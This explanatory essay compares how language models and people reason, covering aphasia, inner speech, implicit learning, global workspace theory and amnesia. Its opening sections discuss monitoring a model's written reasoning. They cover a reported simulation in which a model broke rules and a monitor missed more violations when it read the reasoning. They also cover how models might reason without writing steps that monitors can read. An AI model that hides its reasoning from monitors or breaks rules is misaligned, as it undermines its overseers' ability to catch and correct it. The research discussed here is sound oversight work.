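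When a model does write out its reasoning, the text can also mislead its reader. According to Exame, AISI had the newer GPT-6.2 Astra check records of a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The newer model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has published neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't reliably measure it. It also contrasts with OpenAI's broader results, in which monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions.

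### Whether hard problems force the steps into the text

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, gave two reasons to expect a model's reasoning to appear in its text. The model may need to write the steps, or it may simply tend to. The argument from need runs as follows:

1. A forward pass can perform only a limited number of dependent steps.
2. Some problems require more steps than that, and have no shorter solution.
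3. In a standard transformer, a result from the upper layers can get back to the first layer only as a written token.
4. A standard transformer that solves such a problem must therefore have written down intermediate results.

The argument is sound, and it fits OpenAI's finding of no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. So when a task requires written steps, they seem to be readable. But the argument does not guarantee this, because a model could in principle write its intermediate results in a form that nobody understands.

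The third premise does not hold for looped models. Fortune (2026) described a report that Astra uses this design. OpenAI's chief scientist and several colleagues objected that the report caused undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of the technique.

The second premise is the main difficulty. A problem that takes people a long time may still have a shorter solution for a network, through recall or parallel work. Nobody can say in advance which practical tasks exceed the limit, and fewer of them now do. At the rate Ward and colleagues measured for earlier models, the length of task a model can do without writing its steps would take more than three years to grow tenfold. AISI's estimate for Astra is rough and comes from different tests, but if it is approximately right, many tasks for which earlier models had to write out their steps no longer require it. Lanham's addition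 test showed the same pattern on a small scale in 2023.

A model still has to write down intermediate results when a task is long enough. If it spends hours on a piece of software, it cannot keep them all in a single forward pass. But a long task contains many short decisions, such as whether to trust a hint or skip a check, and each of these may easily fit in one pass. The model may therefore not write down what influenced these decisions.

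When a model could do a task silently, whether it writes out its reasoning depends on habit, which training can strengthen or weaken. Writing tokens takes time and money. Inc. Russia cites earlier OpenAI work in which a smaller model with long reasoning could sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power, so developers have a reason to prefer the larger, less transparent model.

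Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will output. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less useful through earlier training, and in other models it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. The reward alone does not guarantee that a model relies on the text to reach its answer, since a justification written for a settled answer also predicts that answer very well. Testing whether the training changes the role of the text would require cutting, corrupting and resampling the reasoning before and after that training.

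## How human thought compares

Studies of people who have lost their language, and brain scans of people with intact language, provide strong evidence that thought can exist without language. Some philosophers since Wilhelm von Humboldt have denied that it can, but few psychologists agree with them, according to the review *Language may indeed influence thought*. This evidence weakens the contrast between a language model that answers a hard question at once and a person who talks herself through the problem, because the contrast assumes that people reason in words.

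### Reasoning without the language system

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often a stroke. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews such cases and describes people with severe aphasia who can still do mathematics, make plans, infer causes and work out what someone else believes. These cases suggest that people can reason without being able to form or understand sentences. In an example from The New York Times (2024), people with aphasia who are shown the numbers 123 and 321 can recognise that 456 should lead to 654.

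Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, tested two people with aphasia, S.A. and G.S., who had extensive damage around the language areas of the left hemisphere. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. For instance, they had great difficulty telling from "The diver splashed the dolphin" who splashed whom. But they could still discover rules. In one task they saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to guess the rule and try it on new lists. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, neither significantly different from the results of people without aphasia. On puzzles with a piece missing from a pattern of shapes, both scored about two standard deviations above the average for their age.

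Two people are a small sample, but even one clear exception counts against the claim that reasoning always requires language. Larger studies find that people with worse aphasia tend to do worse on some reasoning tasks. Kean and colleagues attribute this to strokes that damage both the language areas and nearby areas that support other kinds of thinking. However, S.A. and G.S. had learned to speak long before their injuries, so their results do not show that anyone could learn to reason without language.

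Deaf children whose parents can hear and do not know a sign language provide better evidence on that point, because they may spend years with almost no exposure to language. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, this lack of language harms many aspects of their thinking and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they can still learn mathematics and work out chains of cause and effect. Language is an important source of knowledge about the world, even if people do not need it each time they reason.

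Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT finds each person's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences with activity when they read made-up words. These areas stay largely quiet during arithmetic, logic and reasoning about other people's beliefs. In the study by Kean's team, participants also judged easy and hard arguments. An easy one might be "If the block is large, it is blue. The block is large. Therefore, it is blue." A hard one requires working backwards, from the block not being blue to its not being large. The language areas responded strongly to both kinds, because participants had to read them, but no more strongly to the hard ones. Activity there was slightly higher when participants discovered a rule for number lists than when they applied a known rule, but the increase was less than a quarter of that from reading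 sentences.

Comparing hard problems with easy ones could miss a use of language common to both. The scanner measures slow changes in blood oxygen, so it could also miss brief activity in language areas. Studies also disagree. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a study of native signers, reports activity in left-hemisphere language areas during a reasoning task. This result is hard to weigh because neighbouring areas respond to many kinds of mental effort. By contrast, *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* reports that the language network responded less when two sentences were causally connected than when they were not.

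The brain scans and the patient studies are good evidence that adults can reason without their language system, but they do not show that thoughts lack the structure of sentences. Fedorenko told the science magazine Nautilus that the field's best guess is that much of human thought resembles computer code. Such a code would have symbols and rules for combining them, but the symbols would not be words of any spoken language.

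Language models may also separate language from reasoning. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of the units in the feed-forward networks mattered most. These units overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks of the same kind and 3.0% between tasks of different kinds. When they disrupted the units for one task, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and 2.5% on tasks of different kinds. Disrupting the language units caused grammatical mistakes but left reasoning largely intact. In the older GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, the same analysis separated only language from everything else.

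Reasoning done by separate units can still involve words. In Claude, the answers to many two-hop questions depended on vectors linked to words, and units that specialise in reasoning could read and write such vectors. However, a person with aphasia who can still reason about spiders has kept the concept while losing much of her ability to use the word. Claude's "spider" vector may likewise stand for a concept that happens to lie close to the word.

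### How much people talk to themselves

Many people hear a voice in their heads. To find out how often, the psychologist Russell Hurlburt has people carry a beeper that sounds at random moments. They note what they were experiencing just before each beep, and an interviewer later asks them about it in detail. In a 2008 study of 30 students, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt found inner speech in only about a quarter of the moments they sampled. Some students never reported it, while others reported it about three-quarters of the time.

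In roughly a fifth of the samples, the students reported a definite thought that involved neither words nor images, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking. In one of his examples, a woman was wondering whether a friend would arrive in his car or his pickup truck, but she was not saying this to herself or picturing either vehicle. These reports of conscious experience may be mistaken, and a person could also use words without being aware of them.

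In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech did worse on a test of verbal working memory and had more difficulty judging whether words rhymed. According to the University of Copenhagen (2024), the groups did equally well at switching between tasks and at telling similar figures apart, although earlier studies had suggested that inner speech helps with both. Nedergaard thinks people without an inner voice may have learned other strategies. Some participants said they tapped with a different finger for each type of task.

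*Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, a commentary on the study, accepts that the groups differed but argues that this does not show that anyone lacks inner speech completely. The study provides some evidence that inner speech helps people remember words and compare their sounds, but little evidence that people who rarely use it reason badly. It did not test long chains of reasoning.

### What words contribute

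Words can help people think even if thoughts are not made of words. People remember fewer words from a list if they have to keep repeating an irrelevant word, which stops them from rehearsing the list silently. Words also help people keep track of what they are doing. Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake (2003) had people alternate between simple calculations, such as addition and subtraction. People switched more slowly when they had to repeat something aloud, especially when the page gave few clues about which calculation came next. Tapping a foot instead had little effect.

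Words for numbers seem to help people remember exact quantities, but they don't seem necessary for matching them. In 2008, Michael Frank and colleagues tested speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language that has no words for exact numbers. When the experimenter laid out a row of spools, the participants could put down the same number of balloons. They made more mistakes when the experimenter showed them the spools and then hid them.

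Kean and colleagues think there are design problems in many of the experiments that seem to show people need words for the reasoning itself. Speaking aloud may be a harder distraction than the silent task it is compared with. For example, Ashley Newton and Jill de Villiers (2007) found that adults who were repeating speech as they heard it did badly at predicting what a person with a false belief would do, but that tapping a rhythm did not have this effect. James Dungan and Rebecca Saxe (2012) then matched the two distractions by how much they interfered with spatial memory, and people reasoned about false beliefs equally well during both.

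Kean and colleagues accept that words let people offload intermediate results, much as digits and diagrams do. Written reasoning can do the same for a language model. A person can silently say "forty-two" and carry on from there, but a standard transformer has to write the number down before its lower layers can use it.

Other researchers give language a much larger role. Watumull argues in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. Noam Chomsky has also rejected the view that language is mainly for communication. One possible reply to the evidence from aphasia is that patients keep an inner grammar and lose only its connection to spoken and written words. But S.A. and G.S. had trouble both understanding and producing grammar, so this reply needs independent evidence that the inner grammar survived.

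### Learning rules that people cannot state

In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber asked whether people could learn rules without being able to state them. He produced strings of letters with an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters could follow which. In a simple grammar, a string might begin with T, continue with any number of Ps, and end with either V or XS. This grammar would allow TPPV and TPXS but not TXP.

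Participants first memorised some of the strings, without knowing that the strings followed rules. Reber then told them that rules existed and asked them to judge which new strings were allowed. In such experiments, people typically get between 60% and 80% right, where guessing would give 50%, but they can say little about the grammar. In 1969, Reber also found that people learned a new set of strings more easily when it used different letters but the same grammar than when the grammar changed. He concluded that they had unconsciously learned something about the abstract structure.

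David Shanks and Mark St. John (1994) argued that researchers running such experiments often asked the wrong question. To show that knowledge is unconscious, they said, an experimenter has to ask about the information the person used to do the task, with a question sensitive enough to detect all of her conscious knowledge. Someone can often judge a string correctly because she remembers that certain pairs of letters occurred together. If the experimenter then asks her for the rules of the grammar, she will fail, but only because she never learned or used them.

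Two studies support this explanation. In Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau's 1990 study, people who studied only pairs of letters from the grammar judged whole strings almost as well as people who had studied whole strings. In an earlier study, Don Dulany and colleagues asked participants to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and the marks could account for their judgements. Learning that survives a change of letters is harder to explain with remembered pairs, but people might still notice that two strings repeat letters in a similar pattern, as MXVVVM and BDCCCB do.

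Zoltán Dienes and others replied with a different test, which asked people how confident they were in each judgement. People could do better than chance even when they said they were guessing. This is some evidence that people do not always know that they have learned something, though a person who feels only slightly confident may also say that she is guessing. People often cannot state a rule that describes their behaviour, but it is much less clear that they have learned the rule rather than many examples and fragments that produce similar answers.

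Researchers have to be equally careful when they ask a language model about its knowledge. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, could not describe how it had added 36 and 59. To find out whether it could report the intermediate information it had used, researchers would have to ask about that information directly, such as by asking whether the sum ended in 5.

### The global workspace

People can report only a small part of what their brains process. Global workspace theory, which began with Bernard Baars, proposes that the brain contains many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a global workspace, which makes it available to all of these processors, so that the person can report it, keep it in mind and use it for whatever they are doing. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache extended the theory to explain how neurons might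 form such a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues drew on the theory when they compared the J-space in Claude to a global workspace.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) accept many of the parallels. They also suggested tests from research on people, including one in which a person must resist an obvious answer. In Claude's version, it read a passage about croissants and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. When the researchers removed the vector for "France" from the earlier layers of the workspace, Claude could still name France when asked to, but it failed to avoid France about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex suppresses a habitual response.

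In the brain, signals travel back and forth between areas, and these loops can keep information active for seconds. In a standard transformer, signals move only from lower layers to higher ones during a forward pass. Dehaene and Naccache point out that many layers can imitate several rounds of a loop, and that writing a token and reading it back creates a real one. But a person's brain stays active even when nothing is happening around her, whereas a model computes nothing until someone runs it.

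Entry into the human workspace seems to be sudden. People shown a brief, barely visible picture see it only some of the time. When they see it, activity spreads abruptly through much of the brain about a quarter of a second after the flash; otherwise, the activity soon dies away. Dehaene and Naccache call this abrupt spread ignition. At first they saw no sign of it in Claude. Later tests with ambiguous evidence showed that the early layers represented the ambiguity, while the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one possibility.

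They still regard ignition as unproven. They propose showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast, to see whether the J-space switches on at some threshold while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. At that threshold, they would check whether many runs split into two distinct outcomes. A brain's response to the same image varies from trial to trial, but a forward pass normally gives nearly the same result each time for the same input, so the experimenters would probably have to vary the images slightly.

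The human workspace also holds very little. People can usually keep three or four items in mind, while about 25 word-linked vectors are active at any one point in Claude. These counts measure different things, since several vectors may represent parts of one idea, and the researchers found only about six coherent ideas at a time in the J-space. People also combine information into larger units. In a study that K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues published in 1980, a student learned to repeat up to 79 digits by grouping them into running times and other familiar numbers. Because he relied on this grouping, the number of digits would overstate how much his memory had grown.

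The count for Claude could also be too low. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the J-space may leave out concepts that have no single token. Claude also has a set of active vectors at every position in the text, and attention can look back at earlier positions, whereas a person who has just heard a long story cannot consult every word of it. The best evidence of a shared limit would come from making the model do two things at once. When Claude had to hold a concept in mind during arithmetic, its performance fell, but only moderately.

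Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that the word "workspace" can suggest. The first is that some of a model's representations are available for reports and flexible reasoning. The second is that these representations form a single stream, in which they compete for space and earlier contents influence later ones. The third is that this stream connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them, as the theory describes. They find the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. On the third, Gurnee's team had not shown that Claude has separate modules of this kind.

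Han and colleagues' results are relevant to the third claim but do not establish it. The researchers studied different models, and the units for different kinds of tasks lay in the same layers and shared the residual stream. Units can specialise without forming modules that work independently. None of this determines whether Claude has experiences, and Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain about that question.

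### Learning while thinking

Dehaene and Naccache list Claude's lack of lasting episodic memory, or memory of particular events in its past, as another difference. Conversations do not change Claude's long-term connections. The two systems therefore differ in how they compute as well as in memory, because thinking in a brain changes the connections that carry it out.

Neurons communicate across junctions called synapses, and recent activity can make a synapse stronger or weaker. Some of these changes fade within a second, while others last much longer. In 1973, Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo showed that brief bursts of electrical stimulation could strengthen synapses for hours in a rabbit's hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Matias Ison and colleagues (2015) recorded single neurons in people being treated for epilepsy. Some neurons that responded to a picture of a person began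 to respond to a picture of a landmark after the patient saw the two together, sometimes only once. The researchers did not measure synapses directly, but the new responses were so rapid and specific that some synapses had probably changed.

If $a_t$ is the activity of a system at time $t$, $x_t$ its input and $W$ the strength of its connections, the difference is roughly

$$\text{brain:}\quad a_{t+1} = f(a_t, x_t, W_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t + g(a_t, W_t)$$

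$$\text{model:}\quad a_{t+1} = f(a_t, x_t, W), \qquad W \text{ constant}$$

The model can learn from examples during a conversation without changing $W$, because $a_t$ includes the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. The difference from human thought is clearest after the conversation ends. A person who works out which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death may remember a week later that it is radon, whereas a model that answers the question in one conversation ordinarily has to retrieve and combine the same facts again in the next.

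### A person who cannot form new memories

People with anterograde amnesia seem to be in a similar position. They keep much of their old knowledge but can form few new lasting memories. In 1953, a surgeon treated 27-year-old Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards, Molaison could still converse, reason and repeat a short list of digits, but he forgot most events soon after they happened.

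The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked Henry Molaison, a patient with severe amnesia, to remember the number 584. He remembered it for about 15 minutes by inventing a scheme in which the digits added up to 17 and repeatedly going over it. Soon after she changed the subject, he had forgotten the number, the scheme and that she had asked him to remember anything. A language model also loses a number when the context that contains it ends, but it does not have to rehearse the number until then.

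| | Molaison | Language model with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old knowledge | Mostly intact, with gaps for the years before the operation | Intact |
| Temporary memory | A few items, lost when his attention moved | The whole context, often many thousands of tokens |
| New facts that last | Very few | None |
| New skills that last | Several | None |
| Connections during use | Keep changing | Stay the same |

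Unlike a model with fixed weights, Molaison could still learn. Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes over three days of practice, although each day he did not remember having done it before. In 1992, Barbara Knowlton and colleagues gave people with amnesia a version of Reber's experiment. The people with amnesia judged new strings about as well as people without amnesia, but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. They could use something they had learned in training without remembering the training itself.

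Molaison even learned a few facts. In a study by Brian Skotko and colleagues (2004), he learned to answer some crossword clues about events after his operation, if he could connect them to something he already knew. For example, he learned to answer "polio" to a clue about the Salk vaccine, which came into use in 1955. A model with fixed weights can make such a connection within a conversation but can't retain it afterward.

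Amnesia is good evidence that a person can use a large body of old knowledge to talk and reason while forming very few new memories of facts or events. It does not show that a brain could do this if its synapses stopped changing altogether. Some neuroscientists think brief changes in synapses help people keep information in mind for a few seconds, so a brain with fixed connections might also lose its working memory.
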